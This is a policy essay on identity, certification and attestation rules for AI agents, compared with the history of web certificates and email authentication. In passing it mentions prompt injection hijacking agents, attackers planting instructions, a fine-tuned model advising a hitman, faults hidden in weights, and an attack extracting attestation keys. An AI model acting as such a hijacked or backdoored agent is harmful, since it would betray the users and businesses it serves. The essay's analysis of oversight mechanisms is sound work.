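In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models made it into real products 12 percentage points less often. About a quarter named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge. Developers who had given up on open models did not name these problems noticeably more often than those who stayed, so compliance doesn't yet seem to be driving people away.

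Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index from the research group Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months, while the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven (reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)). Benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

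The neighbour faces a larger gap than these averages because the strongest open models don't fit on a home computer. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model, while the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below it.

### Naming a responsible person

A rule that requires only a responsible person places no requirements on the model. The neighbour proves her identity to the issuer, registers a key and lets her software sign with it. If she later swaps the model or changes its instructions, the register is still correct.

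Some businesses would have to reorganise if the rule required a separate identity for each agent. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

A deployer who meets the requirements gives up anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that losing it can endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. It can also undermine research. A researcher who sends out agents to check whether a shop charges some customers more can't use a key the shop recognises, because the shop could show those agents its lowest price. Keeping her name in a confidential register wouldn't help if her agents used the same key on every visit.

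### Certifying an agent that its owner can change

A behaviour certificate describes the agent as it was when it was tested. Afterwards the neighbour can fine-tune the weights, change the instructions or connect a new tool, such as her bank account. OpenClaw keeps an agent's lasting values and goals in a text file called SOUL.md, which she can edit in a minute. Otsuka and colleagues find most identity-related weaknesses in the instructions and tools around the model, because an attacker can plant instructions or abuse a tool without changing the model itself.

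Small changes to the weights can also have wide effects. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the example of a public model that someone fine-tuned on insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also advised people unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. So if a deployer says it has changed only how the agent handles invoices, a certifier can't safely limit testing to invoices.

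Thorough retesting takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than one task in 1,000, a certifier needs about 3,000 runs without a breach, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Software can easily detect some breaches, such as an email to a forbidden address, but a person may need to read the record to detect others, such as a purchase that served the seller better than the user.

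Deployers also can't vouch for every part of their agent. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, rejects the division of models into open and closed because each of an AI system's eight components can be open to a different degree: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions), operational controls and records, the application, and the people involved. The neighbour can show a certifier her weights, prompt and logs, but usually not the training data. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

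A certification rule can also give a duty to someone who can't carry it out. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight frontier models could not have satisfied California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because a developer can't update released copies or prevent their misuse. But a deployer can monitor, update and switch off her own copy, so it is reasonable to require her to keep supervising it, even where the developer couldn't.

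### Showing which model is running

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A certifier can therefore test a model and write its hash on the certificate.

Open weights are an advantage here because an outside auditor can download the exact file, check its hash and repeat the tests. With a closed model, the auditor needs the provider's cooperation to do this.

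But the weights are only part of the agent. Deployers often save fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments that the software applies when the model runs. The original file keeps its hash even if the adapter changes the agent's behaviour completely. A safer certificate would combine the hashes of every part:

c = SHA-256(h_weights ‖ h_adapter ‖ h_instructions ‖ h_tools ‖ h_software)

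Here h is the hash of each part and ‖ means joining the strings end to end. A change to any part changes c.

Deployers can also keep signed records of modifications. Each record would list the model's old and new hashes, a hash of the training data, and the training method. Together, the records would trace the model back to the developer's release. The signatures show who vouched for each step, but not whether the record is true. A certifier could repeat the fine-tuning to check, but the same training on different chips rarely produces identical weights, so an honest deployer might fail.

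A verifier needs attestation to link the declared model to the order. Apps on some phones already use attestation to check that nobody has altered the phone's software. For a model, it could work as follows.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip records a hash of the software that loads.
3. That software hashes the weights, adapter and instructions before it runs them, and creates a new signing key for the agent inside the protected part of the machine.
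4. A verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The chip signs the random number, the hashes and the agent's public key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those on the certificate.

The agent's key never leaves the machine. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy a model's weights and run many instances, so an instance is unique only if it is linked to this kind of hardware.

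#### What attestation costs

Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that its protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

The hardware is the main expense, because Nvidia has generally reserved this feature for data-centre and professional chips. Assuming a suitable chip rents for $3 an hour, the neighbour would pay about $26,000 to keep it on all year, or $1.50 for a half-hour errand. A hosting company that keeps the chip busy with many customers' tasks can charge each of them far less.

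Owning the machine also makes the proof less convincing. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys from Intel server processors, using physical access and equipment worth less than $1,000. The neighbour can open her own machine, whereas a hosting company's customers normally can't open its servers. Verifiers might therefore trust attestation from a large data centre more than from a private house, and a rule that required attestation would push people to rent servers.

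Even perfect attestation does not show who owns the agent or whether a prompt injection has hijacked it. It also covers only what runs inside the protected machine, so it would not show that a browser on another computer had altered the order.

### What fine-tuning does to a certificate

Suppose a travel agency obtains a certificate for an open-weight booking agent in March. In April it fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old bookings so that it uses the right fare codes. The new version behaves the same way in 2,998 of 3,000 test tasks, but its hash is entirely different. An airline that compares the hash with the certificate finds no match and refuses the agent. The agency must pay for another test or go back to the old version.

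The airline can't tell from the hash how much a model has changed. A model with one slightly altered parameter looks as unfamiliar as one that somebody has trained to commit fraud. Hobbyists would have this problem without meaning to change anything, because they often compress a model to fit on their graphics card, which also changes the hash.

Exempting small modifications would be risky, given how far the effects of the insecure code spread. A certifier could instead keep the old certificate valid for a few weeks while it tested the new version, provided the agency had signed a record of the change. It could also certify limits that separate software enforces, such as a cap of $500 per booking. The cap would still apply after any change to the model, although the agent could still book the wrong flight for less than that.

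### Closed agents change too

A closed provider can change its model, instructions or tools, and an outside certifier may never know. Hadfield points out that it is hard to tell whether a provider has modified a proprietary model since its evaluation, or which version answered a particular request. A rule that voided the travel agency's certificate after every change, but let the provider simply state that nothing important had changed, would favour the provider for no safety reason.

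The versions in use also change quickly. AI models on Vercel's gateway now have a half-life of six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026). The June draft of the AI AGENT Act allows 180 days for evaluating an application. If a model's use halves every six weeks, only about 5% of it remains after that time. A certificate for one exact version, open or closed, could arrive when hardly anyone still used it.

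Providers have one advantage, which is that they can correct a fault for every customer at once, while an open-weight developer has to hope that deployers install the new version. That is a reason to ask deployers how they handle updates, but not a reason to assume that only open models change.

### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose the travel agency's agent books forty seats instead of four. A company abroad trained the model, a volunteer modified it and posted the result online, a hosting company runs it, and the agency wrote the instructions.

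Nobel and colleagues explain that the original developer would be hard to sue in the United States. Open-source licences disclaim liability, and American law generally blocks negligence claims for purely financial losses. The developer can also argue that it gave up control when it released the weights. Nobel and colleagues see a perverse incentive here, because releasing dangerous weights outright may carry the least legal risk, while a developer that publishes its logs and safety tests gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

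The volunteer who modified the model knows what changed, but may have posted it under a nickname and earned nothing. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a modifier counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An ordinary volunteer would use far less.

Nobel and colleagues consider making hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, though this might make hosts reluctant to serve legitimate customers. The host can switch the agent off, but it cannot know that forty seats was a mistake. Nobel and colleagues also suggest a "duty to inquire" for users, which would require a deployer to read a model's documentation and any vulnerability reports, with more care for riskier uses.

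The deployer is the most practical party to name in an identity register. The agency chose the model and gave it a payment card, and of the four parties only the agency knew how many people were travelling. It may not deserve all the blame, since no reasonable check would have found a fault deliberately hidden in the weights. But the register only needs to give the airline a starting point, and the agency could then pursue the others. If the law made the registered deployer pay in every case, small firms would carry risks they cannot detect or afford. Nobel and colleagues warn that a blunt liability rule could deter new entrants and strengthen incumbents in this way.

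### Developers and deployers abroad

Naming the deployer also helps keep foreign open models available. If every agent needed a model whose developer had registered locally, deployers could lose many popular open models, because a company that gives its weights away has little reason to appoint a representative in each country. Most of the popular open models on OpenRouter, another gateway, come from Chinese companies. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models there were Chinese, and they processed 111 of its 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

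The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, but exempts free and open-source releases unless the model poses a systemic risk. Hadfield would also penalise commercial buyers who don't check a model's registration, which would push foreign developers that sell access to register but have less effect on those that give their weights away. A local hosting company could register in the developer's place, as an importer does for foreign goods, but this wouldn't help the neighbour, who has no host.

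Foreign deployers would need their own address for receiving legal papers. American states already require companies to name someone who can accept these papers, and commercial services do this for a few hundred dollars a year or less. An online travel agency in Nairobi could afford that, but a student there who wants one pair of American running shoes probably wouldn't bother. An address also wouldn't guarantee that the shop gets paid, since it might still have to enforce a judgment in a Kenyan court.

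### Which deployers could comply

The ratings below assume that a certificate covers one exact version of the agent, and that proof of the running model requires attestation.

| Deployer | Name a responsible person | Keep a behaviour certificate valid | Prove which model is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist at home | Met easily, with a loss of anonymity | Not met if she keeps changing the agent | Not met on a home computer; met at a cost on a rented server |
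| Start-up | Met easily | Met at a cost for each new version | Met at a cost, usually through a host |
| Firm that keeps data in-house | Met easily | Met at a cost for each new version | Met at a cost, with its own server hardware |
| Researcher | Met at a cost, since a known key can spoil a test | Not met where modifying the model is the purpose | Met at a cost |
| Company that hosts open models | Met easily | Met at a cost; customers' modified versions need their own tests | Met at a cost that many customers share |
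| Deployer abroad without a representative | Not met until it appoints one | Met at a cost, if the certifier accepts foreign applicants | Met at a cost |

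## What happened when websites had to have certificates?

The web has already had a mandate of this kind. In 2015, most websites that bought certificates were shops, banks and others that handled money or passwords. By 2018 almost every site needed a certificate, because browsers had started to warn visitors about sites that lacked one. The change did not shut out small sites, since a nonprofit had begun to give certificates away shortly before. But a free certificate doesn't identify who runs the site, which is the main thing an agent identity is supposed to establish.

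### What a certificate vouches for

A web certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a domain name such as example.com. When a shopper opens a shop's page, her browser uses the key to set up an encrypted connection. The certificate lets the browser check that the key belongs to the shop's domain and not to somebody intercepting her traffic.

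A browser accepts certificates only from authorities it already trusts. Apple, Google, Mozilla and others each keep a list of authorities that meet their standards, as Increment explains, and the lists differ slightly. An authority usually signs websites' certificates with an intermediate key, which it has signed with a more closely guarded "root" key. The browser follows these signatures back, along what is called the chain of trust, and accepts the certificate if they end at a root on its list.

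Authorities offer three grades of certificate, which Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, describe.

| Grade | What the authority checks | Who does the checking | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain validation | That the applicant controls the domain name | Software | The domain name |
| Organisation validation | Also the applicant's business registration | Staff, from documents | The registered organisation |
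| Extended validation | The same, with more intensive checks | Staff, from documents | The registered organisation, with more confidence |

### From $178 to nothing

In 2015, the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate for a single domain name. The buyer had to generate a key, send a request, wait, sometimes for days, and edit the server's settings by hand. Even when the certificate arrived at once, installing it often took more than an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. One authority, StartCom, gave free certificates to non-commercial sites but charged to revoke them. That became a problem when a security flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their keys.

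A large shop would hardly notice these costs. For somebody's recipe page, $178 could easily be more than the cost of hosting it.

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It grew out of projects at Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and a nonprofit called the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs it. It offers only domain validation, because software can do all of it:

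1. A program on the website's server registers a public key with Let's Encrypt and asks for a certificate for, say, example.com.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token.
3. The program puts a file containing the token at a set address on example.com.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the token is there, whoever runs the program controls the site, and Let's Encrypt signs the certificate.

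The certificate lasts 90 days, and the program repeats the exchange before it expires.

Browser makers then imposed a mandate themselves, without any law requiring it. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Other browsers introduced similar warnings. The timing helped small sites, because free certificates had been available for more than a year before the first warning. If the warnings had come in 2014, the owner of the recipe page would probably have had to pay for a certificate or let the warnings put off her visitors.

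#### Which sites got certificates

Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier, according to ISRG (2025). In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) still put the number at over 750 million. Less popular sites have relied on it more. Among sites with encryption in January 2019, it had certified 5% of the 1,000 most popular and 35% of the top million.

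Many small sites got certificates from their hosting companies without doing anything. People who ran their own servers, the closest equivalent of people who run their own agents, could also get them. Aas and colleagues found that half of the internet addresses that requested certificates in the winter of 2018–19 used Certbot, EFF's free program, which is popular with people who run individual servers. Those addresses accounted for only about 16% of the certificates, because hosting companies request so many at once. Portnoy and Warren (2026) report in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that Certbot now serves nearly 50 million domains.

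Encrypted traffic grew quickly as well. According to ISRG, 39% of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt started, and over 95% are today in many parts of the world. Let's Encrypt's ten-year review, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a lower current figure of about 80% for Firefox users.

These percentages are weak evidence about small sites, because popular sites account for much of the traffic and mostly used certificate authorities other than Let's Encrypt. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates secured only 3.7% of new connections in a test version of Firefox. Counting sites is more useful. Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular, and the number without encryption fell from 62,142 in September 2015 to 20,362 in January 2019. The warnings and the free certificates came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

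#### Who pays for free certificates

Free certificates are cheap to provide. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, spent $7.93 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*. That is about 1.6 cents for each website it served, and only about half of its 2025 spending went to Let's Encrypt. Donated services and hosting keep its spending down.

Large technology companies paid for most of this at first. Akamai, Cisco, Mozilla and EFF made the first commitments in 2014, and corporate sponsors still supplied 83% of the money in 2018. By 2025 sponsorship had fallen to 40%, and most of the rest came from grants and donations. Meta has since become a major sponsor, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is investing more than €1 million.

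The older authorities did not cut their prices in response. The same five charged an average of about $185 in 2019, slightly more than before. Hobbyists had faced a large bill despite competition among sellers, until a subsidised newcomer removed it.

### Who decides which authorities count

No browser initially had Let's Encrypt's root on its list of trusted roots, so browsers would have rejected its certificates. ISRG considered buying a trusted root from another authority, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million. In October 2014 it instead made an agreement with IdenTrust, an established authority, which signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificate so that browsers would accept it immediately. Let's Encrypt's own root was not on all the major lists until August 2018, so the newcomer that made certificates free depended on an incumbent's goodwill for years.

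Browser makers can also remove an authority, even a large one. In 2017 Google accused Symantec, then one of the biggest, of failing to supervise partners who had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called the figure exaggerated, but Google phased out Chrome's trust in its certificates during 2018, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Among the sites that Aas and colleagues tracked, the number using Symantec or its GeoTrust and Thawte brands fell from 17,215 to 561 in a year, while the number using DigiCert nearly tripled. After a series of compliance failures at Entrust, Google stopped accepting new Entrust certificates in Chrome in November 2024, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

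In both cases websites had months to switch, and the browser makers had published their reasons. But the certificate authorities had no alternative to the browser makers' approval, since a certificate that Chrome rejects is almost useless to a public website.

Browser makers and certificate authorities write the detailed rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) describes the forum as primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. In July 2026 HARICA, which supplies certificates to CESNET's users, had to revoke some within five days because it had broken its own policy when issuing them. In April the authority SSL.com revoked and reissued many certificates over a procedural fault, although its *Compliance Update* (2026) reports no security problem. Sites that renew automatically can replace revoked certificates with little trouble,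 but those that renew by hand have to hurry. The forum's rules will limit certificates to 47 days by 2029, which will make renewing by hand impractical for almost everyone.

#### Sanctions

Certificate authorities sometimes shut out websites for reasons unrelated to their size or online conduct. In June 2026 GlobalSign, a Japanese authority, began revoking the certificates of Russian companies after new forum rules on screening applicants took effect, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026). Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reports that by November foreign authorities had revoked 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organisations.

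Russia has a state certificate authority, but only Russian browsers accept its certificates. Meduza's *It's safe and it won't affect your device* (2026) relays reports that Chrome, Safari and Edge users could no longer open some Russian sites, and that the government was asking people to install its certificates themselves. In June, the state authority covered just 17 websites in the data behind IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026), while Let's Encrypt covered about 74% of .ru sites. A national register of agents would have the same problem if foreign shops did not recognise it.

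Let's Encrypt says American sanctions bar it from serving certain parties, though exemptions let it serve private people and organisations in several heavily sanctioned countries. A free issuer can therefore still exclude people, and one that most small operators depend on could exclude many of them at once if the law changed.

#### A concentrated market

That dependence has grown. In mid-2026 Let's Encrypt issued 55.65% of public certificates, Google Trust Services 14.07%, and Sectigo and ZeroSSL together 14.02%, according to TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). These shares alone give a score of about 3,490 on the concentration index that Johnson and colleagues used for website vendors. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

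Let's Encrypt has an even larger share when websites are counted instead of certificates, at nearly 68% of sites whose certificate authority is known, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026). Counting certificates can exaggerate the share of an authority whose certificates expire quickly, because every renewal is counted again.

The mandate did not entrench the firms that led the market when it arrived. Comodo, now called Sectigo, fell from 36.4% of the market in 2015 to 11.2% in 2026, and Symantec left. The new leader, Let's Encrypt, is a nonprofit that issues certificates for free. Its method of issuing them is an open standard, so a site can switch to another authority that supports it by changing a few settings. Concentration still carries risks, because one authority's mistake can affect many sites. In January 2022, Let's Encrypt had to revoke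 about two million certificates after an error in its checks.

Browser makers have kept more lasting power than any certificate authority. Google's position is especially strong because it makes the most popular browser, helps write the forum's rules and runs the second-largest authority. Symantec and Entrust both had real compliance problems, and nothing in either case shows that Google removed them to help its own authority. Even Let's Encrypt needs browser makers' cooperation to change its certificates. It hopes to offer a type in early February 2027 that resists attacks by quantum computers, but according to its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026), the date depends partly on browsers and the programmes that manage their trust lists.

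### What the free certificate leaves out

Applicants don't have to give a name to get a Let's Encrypt certificate. They could once add an email address, but in June 2025 Let's Encrypt stopped storing these addresses and deleted the millions it had, to protect its users' privacy. An investigator who wants to know who runs a site must ask someone else, such as the domain registrar or hosting company. A shop that wants to know who runs an AI agent is in much the same position with Web Bot Auth, which also ties keys to domain names.

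Criminals get valid certificates as easily as everyone else, so a certificate reveals little about its owner's intentions. The security company PhishLabs found that 49% of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, used encryption in the third quarter of 2018 and 84% did in the last quarter of 2020. Free certificates did not necessarily cause more phishing, since honest sites adopted encryption over the same years and browsers had begun to warn visitors about any site without it.

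Some critics want certificate authorities to refuse certificates to dangerous sites. Aas and colleagues reply that an authority cannot see what a site publishes after it gets its certificate, and can only penalize the site by cutting off its whole domain. They give the example of a major news site losing its certificate because one advertisement on one page carried malware. Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Google's list of unsafe sites but stopped. It thinks browsers are better placed to block individual pages.

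An issuer of agent identities couldn't foresee an agent's conduct either, but it could at least record the owner's name.

#### Certificates that name a company

Certificate authorities also sell certificates that name a legal entity, and browsers used to display the name prominently for one type, called extended validation. Research found that people did not notice or understand the difference, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar. Someone still has to submit and check documents for certificates that name an entity, so they have stayed slower to get and more expensive than other certificates. In 2019 more than 83% of the 100 most popular sites used them, though they made up 18% of all trusted certificates.

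A verified name can also mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll spent about $177 to register a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and get an extended-validation certificate for it, although the well-known payments company Stripe is a different business. A shopper who saw the name in her browser would have learned nothing useful, but an investigator could have used Kentucky's company register to look for Carroll. Browsers demoted these certificates because they failed to warn visitors, but that doesn't settle whether they help to find someone after harm has occurred.

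Agents could bring the higher grades back into use, because a shop's software, unlike a shopper, would detect which grade an agent has. Browsers accept a free certificate for the recipe page as readily as an expensive one for a bank, and free certificates would have done little for small sites otherwise. If shops admitted only agents with the more expensive grade, a free identity would be of no use to the neighbour, and her agent's access would again depend on what she could afford.

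## What happened when email senders had to authenticate?

Anyone with a domain name can prove where an email comes from for free, without a certificate or anybody's approval, so email never needed a free certificate authority like Let's Encrypt. The largest mailbox companies now require this proof. Google and Yahoo began in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Authentication alone does not seem to have shut out small senders. But someone who runs her own mail server can pass every check and still have her messages land in the spam folder, because the receiving company also makes private judgements about her server and rarely explains them.

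### How a receiving server checks a sender

Email's designers included no way to check senders, so anyone could put a bank's address in a message's "From" line. Three later methods address this: SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance). Suppose a choir runs its own mail server under the domain choir.example and sends rehearsal times to 60 members, who all use Gmail.

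1. The choir's server connects to Google's and gives a return address for failed deliveries. Google's server can see which internet address the connection comes from.
2. For SPF, Google's server looks up the domain in the return address, finds the choir's list of permitted servers, and checks that the connecting server is on it.
3. For DKIM, the choir's server has signed the message with a private key. Google's server fetches the matching public key from the choir's domain and checks that nobody has altered the signed parts.
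4. For DMARC, Google's server checks that a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. If neither matches, it looks up what the choir wants receivers to do with such messages: nothing, quarantine them or reject them.
5. Google's filters then deliver the message, put it in the spam folder or refuse it.

Without the comparison in step 4, a fraudster could pass the first two checks with his own domain and still show the reader a bank's address.

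The choir publishes all three records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domain names. Publishing them costs nothing beyond the price of the domain, and there is no central issuer to apply to. Like Web Bot Auth, the records identify a domain rather than a person.

DMARC joined the internet's formal standards track in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Even so, a domain owner's DMARC policy is only a request. The IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* says receivers may consider it when they decide how to handle a message.

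### How authentication became compulsory

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022, and announces stricter rules alongside Yahoo. Google's *Email sender guidelines* list the rules that took effect on 1 February 2024. All senders to personal Gmail accounts need SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection, and a spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Those who send 5,000 or more messages a day need SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and must let people unsubscribe from marketing lists with one click.

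The extra duties therefore fall on large senders, who are best able to meet them. The threshold can still apply to a small organisation, because Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages in a day, even once, is permanently classed as a bulk sender. A charity that sent one emergency appeal to 5,000 Gmail users would keep that status even if it never again wrote to more than fifty. Yahoo's definition is less precise. Mailgun reports that Yahoo's product director, Marcel Becker, thinks any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

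Google enforced the rules gradually. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of noncompliant messages and planned to start rejecting them in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. It stepped up enforcement again in November 2025. Microsoft applied similar requirements from 5 May 2025 to domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, according to its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. It first sent noncompliant messages to the junk folder and now rejects them, according to its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

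### What happened to spam and phishing

By Google's count, the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75% after the 2022 requirement. It fell by another 65% after the 2024 rules, or 265 billion messages in that year. Google gave the 2024 figures to Forbes, and Valimail, which sells authentication services, repeats them in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If the two percentages are comparable, about 9% of the original amount remained (0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.09). Outsiders can't easily check these numbers because only Google can see all of Gmail's incoming mail.

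Many senders did the minimum. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) examined the DNS records of the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found that 458,467 had a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those records had a policy of quarantining or rejecting every message that fails authentication. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, has a policy of taking no action, which is enough to meet Google's requirement.

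It is harder to tell whether people received fewer scams. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Google credits security features it launched over the previous year but does not separate the effect of authentication from that of better filters.

Filters seem to stop far more spam than authentication does. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam that criminals relayed through home internet connections. Content filters accounted for 69.49% of the failed deliveries, blocklists of internet addresses for 30.19%, and failed authentication for 0.31%. The study appeared in April 2024, just as Google planned to start rejecting unauthenticated mail, so authentication may stop more spam now. Receivers also refused many connections before seeing a message, and some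 of those messages might have failed authentication.

A spammer can register a domain and publish correct authentication records for it. Attackers can also send through servers that receivers already trust. *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery* describes a 2024 campaign that sent an average of 3 million phishing emails a day through Microsoft's Office 365 and the security company Proofpoint. Authentication mainly makes it harder to send mail that appears to come from someone else's domain. This lets receivers judge a sender by the mail it has sent itself, and those judgements now matter more to small senders than the authentication rules do.

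### How far mail hosting has concentrated

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate et al., 2021) followed 93,538 popular domains from 2017 to 2021. It looked at how each mail server identified itself when a computer connected, because a server's DNS name can be misleading about who runs it. For example, mailhost.gsipartners.com looked like a company's own server but belonged to Google.

Berezin used DNS names alone, so his count probably overstates how many domains run their own servers. Toorop's *Who is "really" running email?* instead counted how often computers looked up each mail server through Quad9, a public DNS service. This method gives busy domains more weight.

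| Study and date | What it counted | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | Popular domains | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | The same domains | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Toorop, October 2025 | Lookups of mail servers | 11.1% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Popular domains, by server name | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

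The levels in different studies aren't comparable, but Berezin's series moves in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' figures. He put the share of domains with their own server at 44.6% in 2016, about twice his current figure.

Concentration is lower among ordinary domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* (DNSArchive, 2026) puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft and GoDaddy, which resells Microsoft's service, at about 26% of all domains that receive mail. Hundreds of regional companies and people with their own servers share the rest. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) found that the five largest hosts served 70.1% of Estonian domains but only 29.1% of Slovak ones. In all five European countries studied, the largest host was a local company, although Microsoft's share nearly doubled from 2020 to 2025 in the three countries with data for the whole period.

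All these studies measure where domains receive mail, but authentication and filtering make sending mail harder. The choir could keep receiving mail on its own server and pay a service to send its messages, and none of these counts would show the change.

### Why people gave up their own servers

In September 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa stopped running his own mail server and declared that "the oligopoly has won". *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) describes the problem as he sees it: a few big companies now act as email's gatekeepers. A discussion on the forum MetaFilter, *email [deprecated]* (2022), lists what he wanted from them: temporary penalties instead of permanent blocks, no blocking of whole address ranges, no silent discarding of messages, and some recourse for legitimate servers. He was willing to keep anti-spam measures, and he did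 not object to authentication in any of these requests.

Sean Kamath, who runs two small servers for his family, described similar trouble in a comment on Berezin's article. Google usually marks his mail as spam, and according to Microsoft's Hotmail, he is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that this is almost always Microsoft's internal list, and that a removal request may succeed or go unanswered. These are individual stories, and people whose mail arrives have less reason to write about it. Some people have run their own servers for decades without serious problems.

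#### Reputation without an explanation

Google keeps a reputation for each domain and internet address, based partly on how often recipients report messages as spam. This can be hard on small senders. If one of the choir's 60 members presses the spam button by mistake, the choir's complaint rate for the day is 1.7%, more than five times Google's limit. A shop that sends 10,000 messages could receive 29 complaints and stay below the limit. Google may well disregard samples as small as the choir's, but its guidelines apply the limit to all senders.

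The choir may also have no way to appeal. According to its FAQ, Google offers "mitigation" of delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet every requirement, so on a literal reading the choir is too small to ask. Microsoft offers support to anyone who follows its rules. In a notice on its support site for senders, it has also acknowledged a fault that may temporarily lead it to reject some addresses more often.

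When Google rejects a message, it sends back an error code and a reason. It sends no notice when it puts a message in the spam folder, so the choir might find out only when singers miss a rehearsal.

Email senders once had more say in whether their mail was blocked. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes how volunteers ran the early blocklists, with fairly open criteria and procedures for getting off them. From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam from large networks of hijacked computers, and filters trained on huge collections of mail caught it better than blocklists did. Mailbox companies own those filters and don't tell senders why a message failed. Users now see less spam, but senders have lost most of their organised means of challenging decisions.

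Gamba and colleagues concede that the history doesn't show whether the improvement required the loss. Some secrecy is useful because a spammer who knew which feature exposed him would change it. But that is a weaker reason to deny human review to a sender with years of good conduct.

#### Blocked addresses

Microsoft warns that it may refuse connections from dynamic internet addresses, which change over time and are the kind most homes have. If the choir ran its server from a member's home, Microsoft could reject the connection before checking the email's signature. Google also requires a DNS record that links the server's internet address back to its name. Usually only the internet or hosting company that controls the address can create this record, so the choir can't meet every requirement on its own.

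Receivers have reason to suspect mail from home connections, since spammers do use them. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* warns that such abuse can also ruin the reputation of an otherwise clean internet provider, and its honest customers then suffer. Early blocklists also harmed honest senders. According to Gamba and colleagues, critics spoke of "digital redlining" when a list excluded whole regions or providers.

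#### Convenience

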